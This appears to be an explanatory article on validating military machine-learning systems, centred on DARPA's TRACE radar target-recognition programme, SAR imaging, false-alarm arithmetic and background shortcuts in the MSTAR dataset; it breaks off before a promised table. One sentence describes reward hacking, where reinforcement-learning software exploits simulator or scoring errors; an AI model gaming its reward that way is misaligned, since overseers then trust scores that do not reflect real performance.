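# Military machine-learning programmes and the problem of validating them before use

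## Learning systems, weapons and what testing is meant to show

In military machine learning, weapons and the equipment around them use software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces want it for tasks that hand-written rules handle badly, such as picking out a missile launcher among many trucks in a radar image, or flying a fighter in a close turning fight. In the United States, much of the early work comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies and universities to try risky ideas. Its TRACE programme aimed to recognise targets in radar images.

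Before a commander can rely on machine-learning software, someone has to show that it will behave acceptably in places, in weather and against opponents that no test range reproduces. Engineers have long-established ways of showing this for aircraft, missiles and ordinary code. Those methods depend on using results from tested cases to predict behaviour in untested ones, which is hard to do with machine-learning software.

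### Programmed and trained software

The US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries have long been able to engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, notes that both run on deterministic if-then code. A rule might mark an object as hostile if it closes faster than a set speed and sends no friendly identification signal. When the rule produces an error, an engineer can find the line responsible and work out which other inputs would cause the same fault. These systems have still had tragic accidents, as the group concedes, but investigators could trace the logic afterwards.

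To build a trained system, developers choose a flexible mathematical function, often a neural network, and run it on many example inputs. A training program adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever the output is wrong. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model for images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. An engineer can read all the code and compute the output for any image she has, but she cannot predict from the parameters what the model will output for a kind of image nobody has tried.

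The two training methods that matter most here are supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, each example is labelled with the right answer, such as "launcher" or "truck". In reinforcement learning, the software tries a whole task many times without a right answer for each step, and a reward function scores the results. Reinforcement learning suits tasks such as flying or jamming, but it is prone to reward hacking, in which the software exploits an error in the simulator or the scoring and learns behaviour that scores well but fails in actual operations.

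### A small example of distribution shift

Suppose developers are building a recogniser to tell launchers from trucks (the numbers here are invented). They collect 10,000 radar images of vehicles on a test range and label each one. They use 7,000 as a training set. Another 1,000 form a validation set, which they use during training to catch overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its examples. If the team happened to image every launcher on wet ground, for instance, the model may have learned to spot wet ground. They don't use the remaining 2,000, the test set, until training is over.

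Of the 2,000 test images, 1,800 show vehicles in the open, and the recogniser gets 98% of those right. The other 200 show vehicles under trees, and it gets 60% of those right. Its overall score is therefore 1,764 plus 120 correct answers out of 2,000, or 94.2%. Suppose an army then uses the recogniser in wooded country, where 1,800 of 2,000 vehicles are under trees. It gets 196 plus 1,080 right, or 63.8%. The software is the same and the 94.2% was measured correctly, but the test used a different mixture of images.

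This is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers trained and tested a system on and the data it meets in use. The Department of Defense calls the quality that the test range lacked "representativeness", and applies the term to labels as well as scenery. Suppose half the vehicles in the test set were launchers, and the recogniser catches 94% of launchers while wrongly flagging 6% of trucks. On the range, 94 alarms in 100 are real. In the field, perhaps one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. Among 100,000 vehicles, the recogniser flags 94 of the 100 launchers and 5,994 of the 99,900 trucks, so about one alarm in 65 is real, even if the ground matches the range perfectly.

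Developers can correct both of these errors by calculation, because they know the separate rates and can reweight them for the new country. A condition that no image covers, such as snow or a new kind of camouflage net, is a worse problem because there is no rate to reweight. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany. Such a model may show no sign of the problem, because its wrong answers can come with as much apparent confidence as its right ones.

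### Why testers cannot simply fill in the gaps

No test programme has ever covered every condition, so engineers usually interpolate. For example, they test an aircraft at chosen heights and speeds and infer how it behaves in between. This works because physical systems mostly change smoothly, and because engineers know in advance where they do not, such as near the speed of sound.

The Department of Defense warns its test teams that neither condition holds for many kinds of trained model. A very small change in the input can flip the output, a property called brittleness. No theory predicts where these flips will occur, and they may be scattered through the middle of the range of conditions instead of at its edges. Brittleness also makes tests harder to repeat, because a crew that flies the same route twice will not give the software exactly the same pixels.

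The Department advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Standard statistical designs may be enough for the average. For the worst case, testers have to search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. A search that finds no failures is inconclusive, because there may be none or the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

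Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. If the specification for the recogniser was a score of 94% on images from the range, the recogniser passes verification but still works badly for an army fighting in a forest. The "validation set" in the example is a tool for training, so a good score on it is not validation in the military sense. With trained software, both checks also apply to the data. Verifying the data means checking that they are good enough to train a credible model, and validating them means checking that they suit the mission and the place.

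Engineers carry out developmental testing during design, first on components and later on the whole machine, to find faults, map limits and check that the machine meets its specification. It yields many measurements under controlled conditions, so it is the main source of evidence for verification. In operational testing, typical soldiers, sailors or aircrew use the equipment in realistic missions, with someone playing the enemy. There are fewer trials and the data are messier, but they are directly relevant to validation because they include the operators' mistakes and the opponent's tricks. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

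Test results are only one part of the decision to issue a weapon. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria. They treat the decision to field as a separate step, in which an authority usually outside the test organisation also weighs need, cost and schedule. They describe justified confidence as a claim structure supported by evidence and an argument linking the evidence to the claims. They study AI agents for command posts and exclude older kinds of machine learning, but the scheme fits the recogniser well. The claim is that it can find launchers in the wooded country, the evidence is its 94.2% score on the range, and the argument has to be that images from the two places are alike. The claim is clear and the evidence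 is accurate, but the images are not alike, and nothing in the test report would show this.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version used "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, but the change makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive does not bind other countries, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition. It also notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

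Autonomy and machine learning are separate matters. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's wording. Even a very advanced machine-learning system for recognising targets may only mark a likely launcher on a pilot's screen. If the pilot still decides whether to attack, the aircraft and its weapon count as semi-autonomous, meaning that they engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator elsewhere actively controls a remotely operated drone, which need not contain any machine-learning software.

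The boundary is less clear in practice. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that scatters before they arrive, and says it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. The same machine can also fall on either side of the boundary. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still approved each engagement. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive, so its wording may change.

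The category of system determines what a tester needs to measure. For the advisory recogniser, the test covers the pilot and the recogniser together. For the remotely operated drone, it includes the radio link and the remote operator. In a fully autonomous weapon, no operator reviews the recogniser's choice, so a false alarm can lead to an attack on a truck.

### From a research programme to a fielded weapon

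For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for nearly $180 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). More than $20 billion of that was for science and technology, the stage that includes DARPA's work, and more than $40 billion was for developing advanced components and prototypes. A project that passes those stages enters formal development, which for the largest programmes begins at a decision called Milestone B. Developmental testing continues through design and is followed by initial operational testing and then fielding. The Pentagon defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use, as opposed to using it in tests, exercises or experiments. A weapon that troops use in operations counts as fielded even if it is called a prototype.

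DARPA does not buy weapons for the forces, and its programmes usually end with a demonstration, well before the question of fielding arises. A demonstration is evidence that something can be done at all. Suppose a learned pilot completes ten flights without a failure. If each flight independently has a probability p of failing, the probability of ten clean flights is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% for every p up to about 26%. Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that fails one time in four. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 flights, all without a failure.

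Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the flights are a fair sample of real use. In a demonstration, the developers typically choose the area, the weather and how the opponent behaves, and their own engineers are on hand. That is reasonable for an agency whose job is to find out whether a military service should fund an idea. But it means a programme can meet all its goals and still leave almost all of the validation to whoever takes over the work.

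Programmes are under strong pressure to shorten testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found the Pentagon still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the officials in charge of Project Agincourt, a 2026 initiative for autonomous systems, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems grow and which they cut. Combat is a realistic test, but its results arrive after soldiers and bystanders have borne the risk that earlier testing is supposed to reduce.

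### Component, crew and change

"It works" can mean at least three things for a learned system, and a result for one of them says little about the others.

The easiest question to answer is whether the component works. Engineers can run a recogniser over thousands of stored images overnight and count the errors, and most published scores come from tests of this kind.

Testing is also meant to show whether the whole system works with its crew. Richard and colleagues stress that some behaviour appears only once the parts and the people are together. With the recogniser described earlier, only one alarm in 65 is real. A pilot who has sat through sixty false alarms may well ignore the next one, and the 94% detection rate is then of little use. A pilot who trusts the recogniser too much will attack trucks that it has flagged by mistake. The Department of Defense classes both errors as automation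 bias, and a test on stored images cannot measure either of them.

Testing is meant to show whether a system still works after the system or its surroundings have changed. When developers retrain a model on new data, it may improve on the new cases and get worse on old ones. They check for this with regression testing, which means running earlier tests again and comparing the results. It is harder to know when to test again if the software has stayed the same but the enemy has bought different trucks. A Pentagon memo of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That saves time on a gun or a net, but for a learned recogniser, a move from desert to forest could be the material change, even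 if no part number changes.

Someone has to monitor the system in service to notice this. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the ten projects were still at an early stage.

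## TRACE: recognising targets in radar images

A mobile missile launcher is hard to attack because it moves, can be hidden and looks much like other large vehicles. A pilot has to identify it by eye before releasing a weapon, and flying close enough to do so brings the aircraft within reach of air defences. Radar can image the ground from much farther away, but DARPA described the false-alarm rate as "unacceptably high", whether people or machines were recognising targets in the images. In 2015 it began Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE), a programme to lower that rate using machine learning on a computer small enough to fly next to the radar. DARPA now lists TRACE as complete.

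### How the radar makes an image

Radar measures distance well but direction poorly. It sends a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the pulse. One-foot (0.3-metre) resolution therefore needs a pulse spanning about 500 megahertz, which is practical.

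Direction is harder to measure. The beam from an antenna of width D spreads over an angle of roughly λ/D, where λ is the wavelength. At 9.6 gigahertz, a common frequency for imaging radars, λ is about 3 centimetres. A one-metre antenna illuminates a strip about 300 metres wide at a distance of 10 kilometres, and everything in the strip at the same distance merges into one echo.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gets round this by using the aircraft's motion. The aircraft sends pulses all along its path and records the echoes, and a computer combines the recordings as if they had come from one very long antenna. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), for example, a simulated aircraft circles its target, and the computer forms the image by back-projection. For each point on the ground, it calculates how an echo from there should have changed from pulse to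 pulse, then adds up the recordings with those changes removed. The contributions reinforce each other if something stands at that point and mostly cancel if nothing does.

The resolution across the line of sight is λR/2L, where λ is the wavelength, R is the distance and L is the length of the flight path. A resolution of 0.3 metres at 10 kilometres requires a path of about 520 metres, which takes under three seconds to fly at 200 metres per second.

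SAR images can be very sharp. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an early recognition system using SAR images with one-foot resolution. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) includes one of these images, which shows a golf course in New York State with the flagpole visible on one of the greens. Fog or thick cloud would not have degraded the image.

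### Why one vehicle has many signatures

Even a sharp radar image looks little like a photograph. Metal reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, so a flat panel sends the pulse away unless it faces the aircraft. A corner where three surfaces meet sends the pulse straight back. A truck therefore appears as a few very bright spots, with a dark shadow behind it where the radar could not reach. This pattern is the vehicle's signature. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) examined images of an American M35 truck in which one bright spot came from the corner where two walls of the cargo bed meet its floor.

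If the truck turns, that corner may disappear and others may come into view. The Lincoln engineers therefore stored 72 reference images, or templates, for each type of vehicle, one for every five degrees of rotation.

Differences between two vehicles of the same type are harder to store in advance. In the 1997 tests, the engineers trained their recogniser on one T-72 tank and tried it on two others. One lacked the skirts that cover the tracks, and the recogniser failed to identify it in 4 of 251 images. The other had fuel drums on the back, and the recogniser failed to identify it in 39 of 255. Fuel drums are ordinary equipment that a crew can add or remove. A tester who had tried only the tank without skirts would have concluded that small changes in configuration hardly matter.

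*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) points out that the signature also depends on the radar's frequency, bandwidth and noise, and on the target's surroundings. Trees hide parts of a vehicle. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar and can overlap whatever stands in front of them. Radar images also contain speckle, a graininess that arises because each pixel combines echoes from many small reflectors, which add or cancel more or less at random.

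Because of this variation, a recogniser has to accept a launcher at any angle, even when it is partly under trees or has unfamiliar equipment attached. The more variation it allows, the more trucks it will mistake for launchers. According to DARPA, opponents exploit this with background traffic and sophisticated decoys. Even if a decoy doesn't look like a launcher to the eye, it only needs to return bright spots in about the right places, which a few metal corners can do.

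### From an image to a target report

Automatic target recognition (ATR) turns such an image into a list of probable targets. The Lincoln system of 1993 is a useful example because its engineers published how each stage worked and how many errors remained after it. It used statistical rules and template matching, not deep learning, but a modern recogniser has to do the same tasks.

**Detect.** The system began by searching for pixels much brighter than the ground around them. It compared each one with a ring of 80 neighbouring cells, leaving a gap so that the target's own echoes would not affect the comparison. It kept the pixel if

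(X − μ)/σ > K

where X is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ring, and K is a threshold that the engineers chose. Suppose that μ is 10, σ is 2 and K is 5 (invented numbers). Any pixel brighter than 20 then counts as a possible target. On rougher ground, where σ is 6, it would have to exceed 40.

Engineers call this a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, because the rate stays fixed as the ground changes, provided the brightness of the background follows a bell curve. Novak and colleagues noted that in high-resolution images it typically does not. They set K low to miss few targets, and got about 30 false alarms per square kilometre.

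To reject clutter, the system then cut out a square 120 feet wide around each candidate. It slid and turned a vehicle-sized rectangle until it enclosed as much radar energy as possible, and measured the texture of the pixels. One measure was the share of the total power that came from the brightest 5% of the object's reflecting points. This share is higher for a vehicle than for a tree, which reflects power more evenly across its points. This stage removed nine in ten false alarms, leaving about 3 per square kilometre, but most buildings and bridges got through.

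The system classified each surviving object by comparing it with templates of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, and choosing the best match.

The system discarded an object as clutter if its best match scored below 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. This left about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre.

By the end of this chain the system had found all 177 vehicles in the open, but the engineers had set the thresholds using those same vehicles, so the perfect score was guaranteed. The fairer test used 162 vehicles under radar camouflage. The detector found 82% of these, and 70% of the original 162 remained at the end of the chain. The classifier correctly identified 85% of those remaining, so the system found and correctly identified about 60% of the camouflaged vehicles.

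The figure for false alarms is weaker than it looks. The engineers tested on only 5 square kilometres of background, so 0.3 per square kilometre means that one or two false alarms were left. A count that small is compatible with a true rate several times higher or lower. And even 0.3 is a lot over a large area. The designers of the Global Hawk drone expected its radar to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day, which at that rate would produce 42,000 false alarms. (The comparison is generous to the recogniser, since the drone would have covered that area at a coarser resolution.)

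A recogniser's ability to reject unknown vehicles should be tested separately, because most vehicles in a real scene belong to no type that it knows. In the 1997 study, the engineers trained a newer recogniser on ten vehicles and then tested it on two it had never seen, the M35 truck and the Humvee, a light American utility vehicle. At a resolution of 0.3 metres (one foot), it correctly labelled 438 of the 499 images of these two vehicles "unknown". Nearly all its mistakes were on the Humvee, which it misidentified in 57 of 244 images, most often as a type of armoured personnel carrier. At 1 metre, it misidentified the Humvee in 222 of the 244 images. Overall accuracy, counting correct rejections, fell from 93.9% at 0.3 metres to 84.1% at 0.5 metres and 45.4% at 1 metre.

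A template matcher can reject an object that matches none of its templates. A simple neural network for ten vehicle types has ten outputs that add up to 100%, so it divides that total among the ten types even when the image shows a school bus. Its designers have to add a way to reject unknown objects, then test it on vehicles they left out of training.

The Lincoln engineers expected their software to work alongside image analysts. Novak and colleagues described a team of seven analysts and a supervisor who took about half an hour to turn radar images into a target report. With the software sorting the candidate targets, two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five minutes. The analysts still looked at each candidate. A pilot in a strike aircraft has no such team, so more of the recogniser's mistakes would reach the person making the decision.

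### What DARPA asked for

DARPA invited proposals for TRACE at the end of 2014. In July 2015 the Air Force Research Laboratory, acting for DARPA, awarded a $6 million contract to Deep Learning Analytics, a company in Arlington, Virginia. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015), the Pentagon had by then invested in radar target recognition for 30 years, but few systems had come into wide tactical use. The programme's three goals correspond to the reasons DARPA gave for this limited use.

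One goal was low power consumption. Existing software needed more computing hardware than a tactical aircraft could carry, so the services either sent the data to a ground station or cut the software down until it fitted, which made it perform much worse. Deep Learning Analytics planned to use the kind of chips that the mobile-phone industry had developed.

DARPA also wanted the recogniser to raise few false alarms when targets were in complex surroundings. It had to learn new targets quickly from sparse data, because older systems needed a great deal of data, computing and operator effort for each new vehicle. Learning from few images matters most for an opponent's newest launcher, which is probably the vehicle pilots most want to recognise and the one with the fewest images.

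The plan covered 42 months in two phases. In the first, the company would develop the algorithms and design a low-power system that worked in real time. In the second, it would improve the algorithms and demonstrate them in flight. The plan limited the demonstration to stationary targets and radar images with one-foot resolution.

Nine months into the contract, the company had a prototype running on a commercial Nvidia TX1 processor. Its founder, John Kaufhold, told Defense Daily that it handled about 200 frames a second on 10 to 20 watts (*Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype*). He did not give an error rate with these figures. They suggest low power was the easier goal, since phone makers and game companies were already paying for efficient chips.

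Kaufhold also described an unusual test schedule in which DARPA would introduce harder surroundings and new types of target after nine months to see how far performance dropped, then evaluate the system again nine months later. If DARPA kept to the schedule, it would have measured the effect of distribution shift directly, which a single score cannot show.

### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

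Testing for "few false alarms" requires a number, which depends on how rare the targets are, as in the earlier launcher example. Suppose, using invented figures rather than TRACE's, that an area has 2,000 vehicles, of which 5 are launchers, and that a recogniser finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. On average it reports 4.5 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so only about 18% of its reports are right.

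Suppose a commander wants 90% of the reports to be right. With 4.5 correct reports, the recogniser can make only 0.5 false ones among the 1,995 other vehicles. Its false-alarm rate therefore has to fall by a factor of 40, from 1% to about 0.025%. Improving detection barely helps, because a recogniser that found all five launchers but still flagged 1% of the other vehicles would be right in only 20% of its reports.

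To show that a recogniser has reached a false-alarm rate of 0.025%, testers would have to run it on about 12,000 vehicles that are not launchers without a single false alarm, by the same calculation as for the demonstration flights. These need to be different vehicles in different places, since a hundred images of one parked truck mostly repeat the same evidence. The 1997 study used 499 images of two unfamiliar vehicles, and the recogniser misnamed the vehicle in 12% of the images.

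Decoys cause further false alarms, which this test would not measure. Suppose the recogniser has a false-alarm rate of 0.025% on ordinary traffic, and the opponent deploys ten decoys, each of which fools it half the time. It now reports, on average, 4.5 launchers, 0.5 trucks and 5 decoys, so 45% of its reports are right. Testers need to measure the rate for decoys separately, but it depends on how good the opponent's decoys are, which they may not know.

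A second look can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first look's. If another sensor, also with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, checks the same 2,000 vehicles, and the system reports only those that both sensors flag, it will report about 4 launchers and 0.2 other vehicles, so 95% of the reports will be right. But a decoy with the right corners is likely to fool both sensors if both are radars. Pilots want to confirm by eye partly because the eye's errors differ from a radar's.

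### What the budget books show

DARPA very likely paid for TRACE through a budget line called "Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Technology". This is an inference from matching aims and dates, because DARPA's yearly budget justifications to Congress do not mention TRACE by name. The line appears in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) and in the editions of May 2017, February 2018 and March 2019. It has the same aims as TRACE: a low-power airborne processor, fewer false alarms, and quick learning of new targets from little data. It began in the year of the TRACE solicitation's deadline and includes a flight demonstration.

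The table gives the latest figure that these four editions contain for each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | $ million | Main work planned or reported | Sum from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11.0 | Measure how well existing algorithms perform; collect radar data | DARPA, February 2015 |
| 2016 | 16.3 | Begin designing the processor; improve rejection of decoys; evaluate the first results | DARPA, May 2017 |
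| 2017 | 23.8 | Learn new targets from minimal data; reduce false alarms | DARPA, February 2018 |
| 2018 | 10.6 | Build the processor; demonstrate the algorithms in flight | DARPA, March 2019 |
| 2019 | 3.1 | Fly additional demonstrations; need less training data | DARPA, March 2019 |

The total is about $65 million, more than ten times the Deep Learning Analytics contract. If this budget line was TRACE's, most of the money went outside that contract, perhaps to radar flights, data collection and other contractors. DARPA asked for $18.7 million for 2018 and $8.4 million for 2019, but the later figures for spending are $10.6 million and $3.1 million.

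The only statement about results is in the book of May 2017, where DARPA reported that it had evaluated a first set of results from the algorithms, "with results matching or exceeding comparable state-of-the-art algorithms". It did not name the other algorithms or give any scores. The comparison is also weak because DARPA had started the programme when existing recognisers raised far too many false alarms, so a new one could beat them and still raise too many to be useful to a pilot.

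Under the heading for performance metrics, each book refers the reader back to the list of accomplishments and plans, which contains no numerical performance targets for TRACE. DARPA did plan for 2017 to try the algorithms on "denied targets", meaning vehicles for which it had little or no training data. That would have tested the sparse-data goal directly, but the later books do not report a result.

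They do not confirm the flight demonstration either. DARPA planned it for fiscal 2018. The March 2019 book lists "additional" flights planned for 2019, but that word is poor evidence that the first flight took place, because the February 2018 book also used it for the 2019 flights when the first flight was still only planned.

DARPA's programme page and these budget books do not give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or any result against decoys, and they do not identify a weapon that uses the software. DARPA may well have measured all three and kept the results classified, since an opponent could use a published decoy result to choose decoys. But outsiders cannot compare TRACE with the 0.025% in the example or judge how much testing was left for whoever took the work over.

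General Dynamics Mission Systems, part of a large defence contractor, bought Deep Learning Analytics in March 2019. That month's budget book includes a plan to extend the recognition software to a cloud computing system at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government. Analysts there can check the reports, as they did in the Lincoln system, so a false alarm takes up some of their time. The book also includes a request for $10.3 million for a new programme, building on the ATR work, to pass targets between different kinds of sensor and gain confidence with each handover. This is the second look described in the worked example, and it will help only to the extent that the sensors make different mistakes.

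### Vehicles that move

The TRACE flight demonstration was to use stationary targets because SAR depends on the scene keeping still. The computer places each object partly by how its echo changes from pulse to pulse, and it treats all of that change as the result of the aircraft's motion. If a truck is driving towards the radar at speed v, the computer misplaces it by about Rv/V, where R is the truck's distance from the radar and V is the aircraft's speed. At 10 kilometres, with the truck moving at 5 metres per second and the aircraft at 200, the error is about 250 metres. The truck appears in the image as a smear beside the road, on top of whatever is really there.

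This disrupts the whole recognition chain, because the detector compares the truck with the wrong background and the smeared echoes match no template. Fast vehicles are easier to separate from the ground than slow ones, whose echoes stay mixed with the ground's, because a fast vehicle's echoes change in a way that no ground echo does.

In 2020 DARPA asked for proposals for a programme called Moving Target Recognition. C4ISRNET's *DARPA issues solicitation for moving target recognition project* (2020) quotes the solicitation's emphasis on "slow moving vehicles whose SAR signatures are superimposed on clutter". Contractors would spend a two-year first phase on detecting, locating and imaging moving vehicles, and would develop automatic target recognition in a second phase only if the first succeeded. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems, Utah State, to develop algorithms that recognize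 moving targets* (2021) reports awards of about $20 million by May 2021: $11.1 million to KBR, $5.2 million to BAE Systems and $4.1 million to Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory.

The test arrangements were good. The contractors supplied the radars and the aircraft, but DARPA designed the experiments on the ground, so no contractor could choose scenes that suited its own algorithm. The vehicles carried instruments that provided a true record to compare with the radar's results. Testers can use such a record to count the vehicles that an algorithm missed, which they cannot do from its output alone. DARPA put further details in a classified addendum to the solicitation, so any accuracy targets may be there.

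### Too few images

DARPA returned to the shortage of training images in March 2022 with a solicitation called *Fiddler* (2022). The agency asked for software that could use a few SAR images of an object, such as a commercial ship, to generate images of it under other viewing conditions. Developers could then train a recogniser on the generated images. DARPA planned a 15-month first phase, followed by two optional phases.

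Suppose an intelligence service has six radar images of a new launcher, and a recogniser has to identify it from 72 angles. The generator must supply the other 66 images. These can be plausible if launchers resemble the vehicles in the generator's training data. But if a corner reflects strongly from one side and none of the six images shows that side, the generator has no information about the corner. It may leave the corner out, or add one that isn't there, and the recogniser will learn the mistake.

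Another approach is to build a computer model of the vehicle and calculate its echoes. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* reports producing 21,600 images in under ten minutes on a single gaming graphics card, which would be 300 images for each of 72 angles. It also says that recognisers trained on simulated images generalise poorly to real measurements because of distribution shift. Here the developers introduce that shift themselves when they choose the training data.

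Two of TRACE's three goals remain research problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, still lists as aims a low false-alarm rate in cluttered scenes and the ability to recognise new types of target from little or no labelled data. It adds resistance to jamming and to inputs that an opponent has designed to mislead the software.

Synthetic images also cannot replace real ones in the final test. A score on simulated launchers shows how well the recogniser agrees with the simulator, and if the simulator leaves out the fuel drums, the test will too. Testers need measured images of the real vehicle that neither the simulator's builders nor the recogniser's developers have used, and these may not exist for a launcher that an opponent has just built.

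## High test scores that did not carry over

DARPA has not published error rates for TRACE, but other researchers have published many scores on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images. The best networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the test images. *Knowledge Without Learning* (Garza, Hellstern and colleagues, 2025) lists several results above 99% and cites a survey's warning that models often overfit the set because it is small and its conditions are uniform.

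### How MSTAR came to have a background problem

Sandia National Laboratories collected the images in the 1990s, and the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released them. The standard version has ten classes: two kinds of tank, four kinds of armoured vehicle, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. A change of two degrees makes little difference to a vehicle's signature.

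The ground hardly changes either. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the images of one class often share one background. The details of the collection that might explain this are not public, but the likeliest reason is that a crew parked each vehicle in one place and the aircraft flew round it at one angle and then at the other. Moving every vehicle through several sites would have meant much more flying. Cost is probably also why researchers still use MSTAR, as *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* notes, since collecting images with an airborne radar is far more expensive than taking photographs.

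Although all the vehicles stood on flat grassland, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that differences in the height, density and water content of the plants affect how the ground reflects radar. Those differences could give a network the same kind of clue as the wet ground in the earlier launcher example.

### Hiding the vehicle

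*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code, tests whether a network can still name a vehicle that has been removed from the image. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image to zero, in both training and testing, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

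Shaya tried to rule out other explanations. The blanked square was the same size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal which ones were large. The contrast adjustment used only the visible pixels, so the hidden vehicle's brightness could not affect the rest of the image. Each result averages three training runs with different random starts. A small network trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the same frames, so the effect does not depend on a large pre-trained model.

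The classifier was probably using the ground rather than the vehicle's shadow. The tip of a long shadow might still reach the frame, and a shadow carries information about the vehicle. But when Shaya doubled the width of the frame, which would expose much more of any shadow, accuracy rose only to 74.9%.

This experiment shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network uses this information when the vehicle is also visible. With only the central 64-by-64 square visible, the network scored 98.5%. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, a 2022 conference paper, reports, contrary to earlier work, that a network classified MSTAR images from target information alone.

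Most of the evidence on what these networks actually use suggests that they rely partly on the ground around the target. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues hid parts of the radar images they gave to a trained network. Shaya reports that accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when the target was hidden, and to 33% when the ground was hidden. Some of that fall may be due to the blanking itself, since the network had trained only on whole images. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by putting different ground behind the test vehicles, and Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

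Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the image contributed in eight networks. They divided every image into clutter (the ground), target and shadow, then used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For clutter C, with target T and shadow S, it is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

where v is the network's score for the correct class when it sees only the listed regions and noise fills the others. Each bracket is the gain from adding the ground to some combination of the other two regions, and the formula averages these gains.

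The ground's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50% across the eight networks. The network that relied most on the ground, with only 27% of its total coming from the target, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%.

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the cause by randomly rescaling the brightness of the ground, so that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness no longer differed by class. This reduced the ground's contribution to the networks' classifications, but networks with many parameters still used its texture, which was another accidental clue.

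### New scenes and new angles

ATRNet-STAR, a newer public dataset, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Its standard test splits the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so every scene can appear in both sets. Near-copies can also appear in both, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. A harder official test uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training and a factory area, a city and a wood for testing.

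Shaya ran the same controls on both tests. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the network named correctly.

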